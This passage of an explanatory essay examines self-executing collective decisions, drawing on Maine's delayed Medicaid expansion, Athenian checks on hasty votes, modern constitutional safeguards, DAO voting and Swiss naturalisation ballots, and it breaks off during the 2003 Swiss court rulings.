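# Self-executing collective decisions: what happens when a vote takes effect without human review

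## From a vote to its effect: the steps and the people in between

A self-executing collective decision is one that a group makes under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, and that a rule or program puts into effect once the votes are in, without further human approval. Most votes are not self-executing. After an ordinary referendum, officials confirm the result, write regulations, find the money and carry out the decision, and at several of these steps an official can delay or stop it. Some arrangements remove these people from the process. A statute may cut budgets by formula, and an organisation that keeps its money in a computer program may let its members' votes move that money directly. Whether removing people is wise depends largely on what they contributed to the process.

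### Maine's Medicaid vote

The people between a vote and its effect played a large part in what followed Maine's 2017 vote on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The federal government and the states fund Medicaid jointly. On 7 November 2017, voters approved a citizens' bill to open the state's version, MaineCare, to adults under 65 with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty line. The Maine State Legislature's *Referendum Election Tabulation* (2017) records 203,080 votes in favour and 141,436 against, or 59 per cent to 41.

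The result became official without trouble. *Order on M.R. Civ. P. 80C Appeal of Agency Action*, Justice Michaela Murphy's November 2018 trial court ruling in the later lawsuit, from the Maine Business and Consumer Docket, gives the dates. The secretary of state certified the count on 27 November 2017, Governor Paul LePage proclaimed the measure adopted on 4 December, and it became law thirty days later, on 3 January 2018. The state's health department then missed all its deadlines, which were 3 April for sending the federal government a state plan amendment (the document in which a state describes a change to its Medicaid programme) and 2 July for adopting rules and starting to cover people.

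LePage opposed the expansion but could not veto it, because Maine's constitution bars the governor from vetoing measures that voters have approved. But the measure did not include funding. Legislative analysts put its net cost to the state at about $54.5 million a year, and the department argued that it could not lawfully spend money the legislature had not appropriated. When the legislature passed a separate bill to fund the expansion, LePage vetoed it on the day coverage was supposed to begin. A week later, the House fell short of the two-thirds vote it needed to override the veto.

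Maine Equal Justice Partners, an advocacy group, had already sued in April together with several health organisations and would-be patients. On 4 June Murphy ordered the department to file its plan within a week, citing its "complete failure to act", as HealthExec reported in *Maine ordered by judge to expand Medicaid*. The department appealed, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court suspended the order for two months. In *Maine Equal Justice Partners v. Commissioner* (2018), the court dismissed the appeal as premature because Murphy had decided only part of the case, and it put the June order back in force. The department filed its plan on 4 September but still wrote no rules. Between July and late September it turned away about 3,500 applicants, according to the state's own figure, which the Bangor Daily News (2019) reported. The department had not written their coverage group into its eligibility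 manual, so its letters told them that "no such coverage group is available in the MaineCare Eligibility Manual".

Murphy's November order addressed funding. The state had already appropriated $417.7 million for MaineCare payments that year, without reserving it for particular groups of patients. A legislative analyst testified that with the expansion, the account would run out on 29 May 2019 at the earliest. Without the expansion, it would still run out on 26 June, and the legislature routinely added money to it. Murphy ordered the department to adopt the rules by 5 December, and later moved the deadline to 1 February 2019.

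By then Maine had a new governor, Janet Mills, who took office on 3 January 2019. She used her first executive order, *An Order to Require Expeditious Implementation of the MaineCare Expansion* (2019), to tell the department to go ahead. Coverage started that month, fourteen months after the vote. According to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Federal Approval of Medicaid Expansion*, 16,797 people had coverage by 29 March, and federal approval followed in April, backdated to 2 July 2018.

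The department had little defence for missing the deadlines. Its funding objection was more serious than the outcome suggests. Murphy agreed that the department could lawfully refuse coverage once the account was empty. Justice Alexander of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court dissented, arguing that a judge should not force officials to set up a programme costing tens of millions of dollars when nobody had appropriated the money. The voters had left a gap in their law, and someone had to decide what to do about it.

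### Seven steps

A collective decision goes through seven steps from idea to effect. The table lists them for a citizens' initiative in Maine, drawing on the Maine Secretary of State's *Process for People's Veto or Citizens' Initiative* and The Maine Monitor's May 2026 explainer, *Debate over trans athlete question puts Maine referendum process in the spotlight*.

| Step | Who acts | What they can stop |
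|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A voter files the text of a law; supporters have 18 months to gather signatures, at present 67,682 | The secretary of state can reject the application, or the petition if too few signatures are valid |
| Encoding | The secretary of state's office and the applicant settle the wording; after the vote, a department writes detailed rules | Either office can change the instructions, and the department can fail to issue them |
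| Vote | The voters | A majority can reject the measure |
| Count | Local election officials and the secretary of state | They can exclude invalid ballots |
| Certification | The secretary of state sends the tally to the governor, who proclaims the result | The governor cannot veto the measure, but the thirty days before it becomes law run from the proclamation |
| Execution | The governor, the department, the legislature and federal regulators | Each can hold back something the measure needs: action, money or approval |
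| Correction | Courts, the legislature, and voters at a later election | A court can order officials to comply; lawmakers can amend or repeal the law |

Encoding means turning what people voted on into exact instructions that an official or a machine can follow, and in Maine it happened twice. The first round was public. Two months before the vote, lawmakers who opposed the expansion persuaded the secretary of state's office to replace "insurance" with "health care coverage" in the ballot question (Bangor Daily News, 2017). The second round took place inside the department, whose head answered to LePage. The department had to translate the new law into its eligibility manual, and the measure stalled at that step.

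Human review is a check by a person who has the power to stop, correct or reverse the execution of a decision. A clerk who only copies figures into a ledger is not a reviewer. Maine's procedure has review at nearly every step, and much of it is routine and useful. In March 2026 Secretary of State Shenna Bellows accepted a petition for a ballot question on transgender pupils in school sports. After a legal challenge she reexamined the petition and, in May, found too few valid signatures. The courts could review that finding. Someone who wanted a measure to fail used the same kind of power to cause the fourteen-month delay of 2017 to 2019.

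### Advisory, binding, self-executing

Those in charge may disregard an advisory vote, but they must carry out a binding decision whether or not they agree with it. Maine's expansion was binding, and Murphy held that it bound the executive branch from 3 January 2018. It was not self-executing, because the people it bound did not carry it out for a year. A self-executing decision takes effect without such people's cooperation. When a decision is only binding, and they fail to carry it out, someone has to notice, sue and win before it takes effect.

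Lawyers use "self-executing" in a narrower sense, to mean that a provision needs no further legislation. The Florida Attorney General, in an opinion on an amendment to that state's constitution, quotes the test from the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Gray v. Bryant*. A constitutional provision is self-executing if it lays down a sufficient rule for people to enjoy or protect the right it grants "without the aid of legislative enactment". A clause that lets a town issue bonds to buy a utility after four-sevenths of its electors agree would pass this test, so the town would not have to wait for a statute. But someone must still hold the vote, judge whether the purchase qualifies and sell the bonds, and a judge will settle any dispute.

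In *Democratic AI is Possible*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish more levels between advice and obligation. Their Democracy Levels framework measures how much power over a class of decisions has passed from a "unilateral authority", a body that can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. They wrote it for AI companies and regulators and borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may be used to persuade people.

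At L0 the authority writes the rules alone. At L1 it consults the public when it chooses and interprets the answer as it likes. At L2 the public process must produce finished rules. These take effect by default unless the authority amends or vetoes them, using a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. At L3 the authority can no longer veto the rules, which apply unchanged if they fall within the remit of the process and are technically and legally feasible. At L4 the authority also no longer chooses when to ask. A binding process begins whenever some condition is met, for instance when a company is about to deploy a new model. At L5 democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how such processes run.

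Maine's initiative falls somewhere between L2 and L3. The governor has no veto, which fits L3, but the legislature may change a law that voters have made or decline to pay for it. Maine also shows that if a decision taking effect "by default" depends on an official doing something, that official can veto it by doing nothing, without giving reasons or meeting any criteria. Ovadya and colleagues partly allow for this when they assess whether an authority is ready to hand over power, by asking separately whether it has committed itself to the results and whether it can bind itself, legally and technically. LePage's administration was under a legal obligation, but there was no technical mechanism to enroll patients without it.

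A self-executing decision can also be subject to a veto. For example, a program might carry out every decision after a week unless a named person cancels it. The decision is still self-executing because it needs nobody's approval. In the framework's terms this would be L2 with a mechanical default, and whoever wants to block the result has to act.

Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level for everything. If the participants know too little or do not represent the people affected, or if the process cannot withstand manipulation, moving up a level may mean "binding to a poorly made decision". The level does not measure quality. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts may stay on the company's platforms, operates at L4 in those cases, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework also permits decisions to bind for a limited period,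 such as two years, which limits the damage from a bad decision without giving anyone a veto over a good one.

### The case for removing human review

The most direct argument for self-execution is that officials cannot refuse the result or weaken it. *When Does Government Limit the Impact of Voter Initiatives* (Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins, 2004) gives reasons to think that what happened in Maine is closer to the rule than the exception, and not just the result of an unusually stubborn governor. In its model, voters have passed an initiative for a policy *p* while a status quo policy *sq* is in force. An "implementation leader", typically the legislature, issues an instruction *L* somewhere between *sq* and *p*, and bears technical and political costs if it changes anything. An "implementation agent", typically a government department, then decides how far to enforce the instruction, and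 there may be sanctions afterwards for falling short. If the leader does nothing, *L* equals *sq*, the agent has nothing to enforce, and the old policy stays in place.

Gerber and colleagues conclude that full compliance is hard to get and, for a large class of initiatives, impossible. Initiative campaigns are expensive, so people tend to launch them for policies that the government has already refused to adopt, and the same government has to carry out those policies if they win. The groups that run the campaigns also often dissolve after election day, which leaves nobody to monitor compliance. The policies most likely to need a popular vote are therefore among the least likely to take full effect. Self-execution would take both choices in the model away from officials, and the outcome would be *p*, or whatever version of *p* someone had written down.

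That qualification matters for both of the Californian cases that Gerber and colleagues open with. In 1986, 73 per cent of voters made English the state's official language. When the campaign's chair complained that San Francisco still printed election materials in three languages, the attorney general replied that the text required officials to publish in English but did not bar other languages. In 1990 voters capped what the legislature could spend on itself, aiming to cut its political staff. The legislators cut their nonpartisan analysts instead, then moved many of those jobs to a new bureau in the State Library, under a budget line the measure had not mentioned. A program that enforced the 1990 cap as written would have allowed this. Self-execution works well against refusals like the one in Maine but much less well against loopholes, though writing instructions for a machine may force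 drafters to find some loopholes first.

It also doesn't prevent a later decision from undoing an earlier one. Missouri's voters approved paid sick leave in November 2024, and the governor signed a bill repealing it the following July, as Fortune (2025) reported. ProPublica described similar efforts in Alaska and Nebraska. Voters in Missouri and Montana pushed back in November 2026, writing a fundamental right to the initiative into their constitutions by margins of 20 and 30 points, according to Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*. Those amendments mainly protect citizens' ability to put measures on the ballot. A court in August rejected a proposal to make voter-passed laws harder for Missouri's lawmakers to change, so it never went to a vote, as ABC News reported in *Missouri court rejects petition proposing protections for laws passed by citizen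 initiative* (2026).

A second argument for automatic execution is that it makes an authority's promise to follow a vote more credible. An authority has good reason to make that promise beforehand, but may have good reason to back out if the result turns out to be against its interests. People who foresee this will discount the promise, and some will not bother to take part. If the result takes effect automatically, they no longer have to guess whether the authority will follow it. This seems to matter most where the authority is powerful and little trusted. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes could help AI developers signal benign intent and offer others stability through guarantees about procedure. Such a guarantee is more valuable if the company cannot quietly withdraw it.

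Execution by program is also fast and cheap. Maine's expansion took a lawsuit, a two-day evidentiary hearing, an appeal and a change of governor, and in the meantime people who qualified for health insurance went without it. Much of the work at issue was simple, because the law set an income limit and a computer can compare an income with a limit almost instantly. Maine's case somewhat overstates the advantage, since no program could have supplied the legislature's money or the federal government's consent. But a program does save time and money on decisions that require no new funding or outside consent, such as a transfer from a fund that the voters already control.

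Finally, people can inspect a self-executing decision before they vote on it. The instructions have to exist in full by then, and anyone with the skill can read them, test them and publish objections. Official discretion is much harder to inspect. It took a court case to establish what Maine's department was doing with its eligibility manual, and Californians would have had to compare the state budget line by line to find their relocated analysts. However, voters who cannot read the program must trust somebody who can, so they still depend on an intermediary.

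Together, these points make a good case when the instructions are right, the vote was fair, and the main danger is an official who will not act, but the case weakens as those conditions fail.

### Error and capture

Collective decisions can fail in two ways. In an error, the outcome is not what the voters meant, though nobody intended harm. Examples are a misplaced decimal in a payment formula or a law that leaves out its own funding. In a capture, a few people gain control of a vote and use it against the rest, for example to award themselves the common fund. A careful second reading may catch an error, and everyone involved will want it fixed. A second reading does little against capture, because those who control the vote want what the text provides. Stopping them takes either a rule that makes control hard to obtain or a person with the power to refuse, the power LePage used. Constitutions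 since ancient Athens have tried to manage the problem with delay and review.

Both failures are practical concerns on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite them. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when its conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages its rules and funds through smart contracts. Its members usually vote with governance tokens, digital units that give their holders votes. In Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, members vote on the transaction itself. Once it passes and a fixed delay ends, anyone can trigger it. Governance tokens are sold on the open market, and a buyer with enough of them can pass a proposal that everyone else opposes.

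## Athens and the constitutional checks on a hasty vote

### Mytilene, 427 BC

In 428 BC Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, rebelled against its ally Athens, which was at war with Sparta. The Athenians besieged the city, and it surrendered the next year. Their assembly, where any adult male citizen could speak and vote, then met to settle its punishment. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that the citizens decided "in the fury of the moment" to kill all the men of the city and enslave the women and children. A warship left with the order for Paches, the Athenian general at Mytilene.

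By the next day many Athenians regretted the vote. Mytilene's envoys and their Athenian friends asked the authorities to put the question again, and they agreed because they could see that most citizens wanted this. Cleon, who had carried the first motion, opposed reopening it. He argued that delay helped the guilty by blunting their victims' anger, and that a city did better with bad laws that never changed than with good ones that had no authority. Diodotus replied that haste and passion were the two greatest obstacles to good judgment. He set guilt aside and argued from Athens's interest. The common people of Mytilene had surrendered the city as soon as they had weapons, and if Athens killed them anyway, the common people of the next rebel city would side with its leaders and hold out to the end. Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands.

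The first ship had a lead of about a day and a night. The envoys stocked the second ship with wine and barley and promised its crew a large reward. The men ate at their oars and slept in turns. They met no headwind, and the first crew was in no hurry to deliver such an order. Paches had read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived.

If a mechanism had executed the assembly's votes at once, the men of Mytilene would have died on the first day, before the second meeting could spare them. In *Making direct democracy work*, Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2018) attribute the reprieve to pure luck. Luck does explain the time available, which came from the width of the Aegean, the weather and a reluctant crew. But the time was useful only because officials had the power to call a second vote and a way to countermand the order. Paches, the only person between the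 decree and its execution, was about to obey. An execution delay, a fixed wait before a decision takes effect like the one at Compound, deliberately provides time to reconsider.

The Athenians passed the decree in anger and wanted something else a day later. They had meant what they voted for, and no small group had taken over the assembly. Their change of mind was only partial, and on Cleon's motion they still executed the men whom Paches had sent to Athens as ringleaders, a little over a thousand by Thucydides's count.

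### Arginusae, 406 BC

Twenty-one years later, the Athenian fleet beat the Spartans off the Arginusae islands, but a storm kept it from rescuing the crews of its wrecked ships. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that the assembly condemned to death the eight generals who had taken part in the battle. The six who had come home were executed before the Athenians came to regret the vote.

At a first meeting the generals blamed the storm, called their pilots as witnesses and nearly persuaded the assembly. By then it was too dark to see raised hands, so the citizens adjourned and asked the Council, the body of 500 that prepared the assembly's business, to propose a form of trial. Theramenes, one of the captains the generals had assigned to the rescue, was now leading the accusers. A family festival fell before the next meeting, and in Xenophon's account he and his supporters arranged for men to attend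 that meeting in mourning dress, posing as relatives of the dead. Xenophon also says they bribed a man named Callixeinus to bring the accusation in the Council. Callixeinus's motion treated the earlier speeches as a sufficient hearing and called for citizens to judge all the generals by a single vote, with death as the penalty.

Euryptolemus, a kinsman of one of the generals, and several others challenged the motion as unlawful. Most of the crowd shouted back that nobody had the right to stop the people from "doing whatever they wished". When another speaker moved to judge the challengers by the same vote as the generals, they withdrew their challenge. Some of the presiding officers then refused to put the motion to a vote, but the crowd threatened them too, and all of them except the philosopher Socrates gave in.

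Euryptolemus next proposed separate trials, with time for each man's defence. He warned that repentance is painful and useless once a mistake has caused a death. The assembly first voted for his proposal, but after someone objected, it voted again and chose the Council's. It condemned all eight generals, and the six in Athens were executed. Xenophon reports that the Athenians soon repented and voted to bring complaints against those who had deceived them, including Callixeinus.

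The assembly had more time to decide the case of the Arginousai generals than it had taken over Mytilene, but the extra time did not help. The accusers used the interval to organise, and the second vote overturned a better first one. If Xenophon, who was no admirer of the democracy, is right about the bribe and the false mourners, there was also some capture of the process. The citizens lacked a pause between the sentence and the executions, and a check that a crowd could not shout down. They did have such a check on paper. Carawan points out in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»* that Euryptolemus's challenge, had he kept it up, would have suspended the motion until a court had ruled on it.

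### The graphe paranomon

Any citizen could challenge a proposal or decree by bringing a *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution for making an unlawful proposal. Once he swore that the measure was illegal, it was suspended until the court decided. The court could annul the measure and punish its proposer. The earliest cases date from about 415 BC, and most historians have assumed that the Athenians invented the procedure to protect their laws from rash decrees. Carawan argues that this purpose emerged only after the Arginusae trial.

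Lyttkens and colleagues describe how this check worked in the following century. At least 501 jurors, chosen by lot from a yearly panel of 6,000, heard each case. They were ordinary citizens, like those in the assembly, but they had to be at least 30, while the assembly admitted men from 20. They often spent the whole day on one case, whereas the assembly got through several matters in a morning. Jurors voted by secret ballot and their votes were counted, while the assembly's officers judged a show of hands by eye.

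The proposer was liable for a year, and his fine could be heavy enough to leave him in debt to the state for life. After three convictions, he lost his political rights. Athenians reasoned that the people could not be wrong, so a bad decision meant that someone had misled them. Diodotus had already complained in the Mytilene debate that speakers were held accountable for their advice while voters were not, and argued that voters would judge more calmly if both suffered equally. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes owed 1,000 drachmas, at a time when a day's wage was about two, and lost the right to bring such cases.

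Historians know of 35 cases between 403 and 322 BC, though one estimate is that there was actually about one a month. Eighteen of the known cases concerned decrees honouring somebody, which seems a minor matter for a safeguard against disaster. Lyttkens and colleagues suggest that politicians used these trials to measure their support. Because citizens cared little whether a given benefactor got a crown, the verdict showed which of two rivals the jurors preferred.

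The power to suspend a measure was easy to abuse. In 336 BC Ctesiphon proposed a gold crown for the statesman Demosthenes, and Demosthenes's rival Aeschines blocked the proposal by oath before the assembly could vote. The case came to trial in 330 (Harris 2019, *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*). The court acquitted Ctesiphon, so one man's oath had held up a lawful proposal for six years. The delay did little harm to anyone but Demosthenes, but delaying a decree to send grain or ships in the same way could have done much more.

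### Modern devices

Nevada's voters can amend their state constitution by initiative only if they approve the same text at two consecutive general elections, two years apart (Ballotpedia, *Article 19, Nevada Constitution*). No other American state has this rule. According to Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion*, 17 amendments reached a second vote from 1980 to 2024, and voters approved 13 and rejected four. Support fell in 14 of the 17 votes, and the average change was a loss of 8.7 percentage points. Two more amendments passed their second vote in November 2026. One establishes a right to abortion (Herndon, 2026, *Passage of Question 6 is a win for women's healthcare*). The other requires voters to prove their identity, and its support fell from 73.2 to 62.3 per cent (Note, 2026, *Nevada voters approve restrictive ID measure*).

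The largest reversal came on a measure to open the electricity market, which won 72.4 per cent of the vote in 2016 and 33 per cent in 2018. NV Energy, the utility whose monopoly the measure would have ended, took no side in the first campaign and spent tens of millions of dollars in the second. It is unclear whether the result changed because voters thought harder the second time or because they saw more advertising.

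Article 19 also provides a check on encoding by barring any initiative statute that requires spending but doesn't raise the money for it. Maine's 2017 Medicaid measure, which included no funding, would have failed that test before anyone voted on it.

Under Articles 140 and 142 of the Swiss federal constitution, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of the people voting and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each and the rest have one, so Appenzell Innerrhoden, with about 16,000 inhabitants, has half as much weight as Zurich, with more than 1.5 million. The double majority stops a few populous cantons from changing the constitution against the will of most of the others. In November 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote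 but failed because most cantons rejected it.

In Italy, the Constitutional Court reviews petitions for repeal referendums before the public votes. Article 75 of the constitution lets 500,000 voters call a referendum to repeal all or part of a law. The petition specifies which words to delete, so a successful vote rewrites the statute without any further act of parliament, which is about as close to self-execution as a national referendum gets. The court therefore checks whether the petition concerns a subject that Article 75 excludes, such as taxes or treaties, and what the law would say after the deletions. In February 2022 it blocked a referendum on euthanasia that more than a million people had signed for. The campaigners wanted to let seriously ill people ask for help to die, but the court found that their deletions would have made it lawful to kill almost any adult who consented, ill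 or not. The ruling prevented a vote on a text that went well beyond the campaign's aim, but it also left the signatories without a vote. When a repeal passes, the president can postpone its effect for up to sixty days, which gives parliament some time to replace the deleted provisions.

In the United Kingdom, the unelected House of Lords can check a hasty vote by delaying most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, a bill that the Lords reject can become law without their consent if the Commons passes it again in the next session. Parliament banned hunting with dogs this way in 2004. The Lords can delay money bills for only a month. The acts make an exception for bills to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which still need the Lords' agreement, so a Commons majority cannot postpone its own election without the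 Lords. Late in a parliament, the delay can become a veto on other bills, because the government may lose office before the year is up.

Courts can also strike down a decision after the vote. In 1992, 53 per cent of Colorado's voters approved a constitutional amendment that barred the state and its cities from protecting gay, lesbian and bisexual people against discrimination. A Denver judge suspended it before it took effect, and in *Romer v. Evans* (1996) the US Supreme Court held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A majority had used the vote against a minority. There was no mistake or capture to correct, so a second vote might well have given the same result. The suspension mattered as much as the judgment, because without it the amendment would have been in force for over three years. A court can review a decision in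 this way only if someone sues and the court can examine the grounds for the decision. The second condition became a problem when Swiss towns voted on individual citizenship applications.

Expiry dates are a safeguard against mistakes that have already taken effect. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later, leaving little time to study its emergency powers. Section 89 ended most of them after two years. Harris explains that in Athens, decrees the Council made on its own authority similarly lapsed after a year. People who want to keep a measure have to act before it expires, and by then they have some experience of it. But useful measures can lapse through neglect, and renewal can become a habit. The US Congress extended surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 several times after their original expiry date.

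### Equity and drafting mistakes

None of these devices deals well with a measure whose purpose is sound but whose wording is wrong. A 1945 Arkansas statute contained a clause repealing "all laws and parts of laws". Taken literally, the clause repealed every law in the state, and a program that executed statutes as written would have carried out that repeal. In *Cernauskas v. Fletcher* (1947), the state's supreme court concluded that the author or a typist had left out the usual words "in conflict herewith", and it read the clause as though they were there.

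Judges correct drafting errors in statutes only within limits. In *Inco Europe v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an amendment that had accidentally removed a right of appeal. It held that a court may add or replace words only if it is sure what the provision was for, that the drafter and Parliament failed by oversight to achieve that purpose, and what, in substance, Parliament would have enacted had it noticed the error. The US Supreme Court was stricter in *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004). Congress had apparently dropped a few words from the bankruptcy code, so some lawyers could no longer be paid from a bankrupt debtor's estate. The court found the result harsh but not absurd, applied the text and left the repair to Congress.

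Aristotle described a different problem, in which a law is worded just as its author intended and still gives a bad result. He writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book 5, chapter 10) that laws are general, but on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. The lawgiver covers the usual case, knowing that exceptions will come up. Aristotle attributes the fault to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawgiver. He defines equity as the correction of law where its generality makes it fall short, and the judge corrects it by deciding as the lawgiver would have done if present. He compares this correction to the flexible lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

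Programmers can write exceptions in advance only for cases that someone has thought of. In other cases, a person must be able to stop the program. But an official who may interpret what the voters meant can also decide that they meant something more convenient. California's attorney general read the English-language measure of 1986 narrowly enough to allow ballots in other languages. He may have been applying equity or evading the result, and the two sides of that campaign would have disagreed about which. The conditions in *Inco* are meant to prevent the power to correct a text from becoming a power to rewrite it.

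### The objection that checks protect the status quo

Each added check gives opponents another chance to block a proposal. Lyttkens and colleagues point out that once an Athenian court could annul decrees, a new policy needed a majority among the jurors as well as in the assembly, which worked like a supermajority requirement and made existing policy harder to change. The jurors were also drawn from a narrower group, because the age limit kept about a third of citizens off juries. The Swiss rule lets voters in small cantons defeat a national majority. Delay can also harm people, as it did the Mainers who went without health coverage for fourteen months.

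Defenders of checks answer that blocking a good proposal is easier to repair than carrying out a bad one. Supporters of a blocked proposal can try again, but a bad decision may be impossible to reverse once it takes effect, as Euryptolemus argued about the generals. This argument is convincing for executions and unrecoverable payments. It is much weaker where the status quo does permanent damage, as it does to someone who misses a year of treatment. It therefore supports strong checks on irreversible acts, but not a general preference for leaving things as they are.

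Nevada's record suggests that a check can delay many more amendments than it blocks. Including two in 2026, 15 of 19 amendments have passed their second vote, though this excludes any that campaigners never launched because winning twice would have cost too much. Majorities sometimes impose such limits on themselves. Nevada's voters adopted theirs in 1962 with 56 per cent in favour, while voters in Florida and North Dakota have rejected similar rules, Ballotpedia reports.

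These checks also differ from what Governor LePage did in Maine. Nevada's voters know before they vote that a second ballot will follow and when, and the Commons knows how long the Lords can hold up a bill. Maine's health department did nothing for as long as it could. The objection is strongest against checks with no time limit, such as the Swiss double majority or the oath that held up Demosthenes's crown, and weakest against a fixed delay, which a determined majority can wait out.

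| Device | Failure it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second vote | Haste, and support that fades once people hear the other side | A wait of two years in Nevada, and a second campaign for well-funded opponents |
| Double majority | A few populous regions overriding the rest | A minority of voters can block a majority |
| Court review before the vote | A text that goes further than its sponsors intend | Judges can keep a question from the voters |
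| Delaying chamber | Haste, and a majority that tries to prolong its own term | About a year, and in effect a veto when an election is near |
| Court review after the vote | Unlawful decisions, including those against a minority | Long uncertainty, and no remedy for acts that nobody can undo |
| Expiry date | Mistakes that appear only in use | Useful measures can lapse, and renewal can become a habit |
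| Equitable reading of the text | Drafting slips and cases that nobody foresaw | Judges and officials can substitute their own wishes |

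## Swiss ballots on individual citizenship applications

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot which foreign residents could become Swiss citizens. A foreigner who wants Swiss citizenship must also become a citizen of a municipality. Most municipalities decided applications by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly, and others left the decision to an elected council. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2013) identified 44 municipalities that used secret ballots at some point between 1970 and 2003, all of them German-speaking.

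An applicant normally needed twelve years' residence. Federal and cantonal authorities checked basic conditions such as a clean criminal record, and municipal officials interviewed the applicant about language and integration. A few weeks before the vote, the municipality sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, age, job and family. Voters marked yes or no for each name, usually on the same day as other referendums. Applicants with a majority of yes votes received citizenship.

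All human review came before the vote. A rejection required no further action because the applicant remained a foreigner. Voters did not have to give reasons, and Swiss lawyers traditionally regarded naturalisation as a political decision that a refused applicant could not appeal. Most applicants already held a settlement permit and could stay in the country. But they could not vote, their children did not get citizenship at birth, and some public jobs remained closed to them.

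### Emmen, 1999 to 2003

Emmen, an industrial suburb of Lucerne, adopted the ballot late, in June 1999, when 58 per cent of its voters backed an initiative to put foreigners' citizenship applications to a popular vote. The initiative came from the Swiss Democrats, an anti-immigration party. A 2003 ruling by Switzerland's Federal Court (Bundesgericht), *129 I 217*, gives the results of the first two ballots. The table adds two later rounds reported by Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster.

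| Ballot | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1999 | A Spanish woman, and an Italian woman with her daughter | Two Yugoslav families |
| 12 March 2000 | 4 applications covering 8 people, all Italian | 19 applications covering 48 people, 38 of them from the former Yugoslavia |
| 2001 | 13 applications covering 22 people, from Croatia, Turkey, Yugoslavia, Britain and Germany | None |
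| A further round before July 2003 | 7 people, from Morocco, Portugal, Italy, the Philippines and Yugoslavia | 12 people, from Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia |

The March 2000 ballot made Emmen notorious. Voters accepted every Italian applicant and rejected everyone from the former Yugoslavia, along with a Turkish family, a Hungarian man and a Polish-Dutch family. A group calling itself the Committee for the Preservation of the Swiss Race had put out a leaflet urging voters to reject "more Yugos in our municipality".

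News reports give conflicting figures for that day. Swissinfo's *Naturalisation issue taken out of voters’ hands* reports that voters rejected 39 of 57 requests, and Gigon Bormann, in *Emmen awaits naturalisation ruling*, adds that all the unsuccessful candidates came from the former Yugoslavia. The Federal Court's figures are more reliable because they add up and the judges relied on them to decide the case. The 23 applications covered 56 people, so reports of 56 or 57 applications seem to have counted people. The figure of 39 is probably a miscount of the 38 people from the former Yugoslavia, and it leaves out the other ten people voters rejected.

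Emmen then suspended its ballots for more than a year. When they resumed in 2001, about 300 people were waiting, and the council put forward only 22. Analysts cited in Swissinfo's *People of Emmen more generous to foreigners* thought the council had picked the most "acceptable" applicants. Officials could not review the result, but they could influence it by choosing whose names went on the ballot. This did not work for long. In a later round, an 11-year-old Yugoslav girl won by 3,294 votes to 3,142, while the 12 other applicants from the Balkans lost by margins of 300 to 600, according to Swissinfo's *Emmen in the spotlight over Swiss citizenship*. By July 2003 Emmen's voters had rejected 97 people, 85 of them from the former Yugoslavia. Gigon Bormann reports that about one in five applications from Yugoslav nationals succeeded, compared with four in five from everyone else.

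### What voters went by

Emmen could have been an exception, so Hainmueller and Hangartner studied what influenced voters more generally. They collected the leaflets and vote counts for about 2,400 applicants in the 44 municipalities. The leaflets contained the descriptions voters had received, so the researchers could compare applicants who looked alike on paper except for their origin. On average, 37 per cent of voters opposed an application, and about a quarter of applicants were rejected.

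Applicants' origin affected the vote more than any other information in the leaflets. The no vote was 13 to 15 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from northern and western Europe in the same municipality, which more than doubled their risk of rejection. Being born in Switzerland lowered the no vote by about 2 points, and ten more years of residence lowered it by 1.7. Speaking the local dialect perfectly made no significant difference, although municipalities were legally required to assess integration.

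Some voters may have known things about their neighbours that the leaflets left out. Hainmueller and Hangartner calculated that this could explain the gap only if the missing information had an implausibly strong effect on votes and was closely tied to origin. They also found some evidence that voters used origin as a rough guide to integration, since good qualifications helped Turkish and Yugoslav applicants but not western Europeans. However, the penalty for coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia was nearly three times as large in the most xenophobic municipalities as in the least, as measured by earlier votes on immigration. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 40 per cent of the discrimination to guesswork about integration and 60 per cent to hostility.

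The voters of Emmen meant to reject the applicants they rejected, and they were a genuine majority, so the result was neither error nor capture. Unlike Colorado's 1992 amendment, their decision had no text for a court to review.

### The rulings of 9 July 2003

Five of the applicants rejected in March 2000 appealed to Lucerne's cantonal government, which first refused to hear them because they had missed a ten-day deadline. After the Federal Court overturned that refusal, the canton dismissed the appeal in March 2002. It argued that citizens' freedom to vote as they wished took precedence unless someone proved discrimination beyond any doubt. The canton doubted that voters had discriminated, because they had also rejected applicants from other countries.

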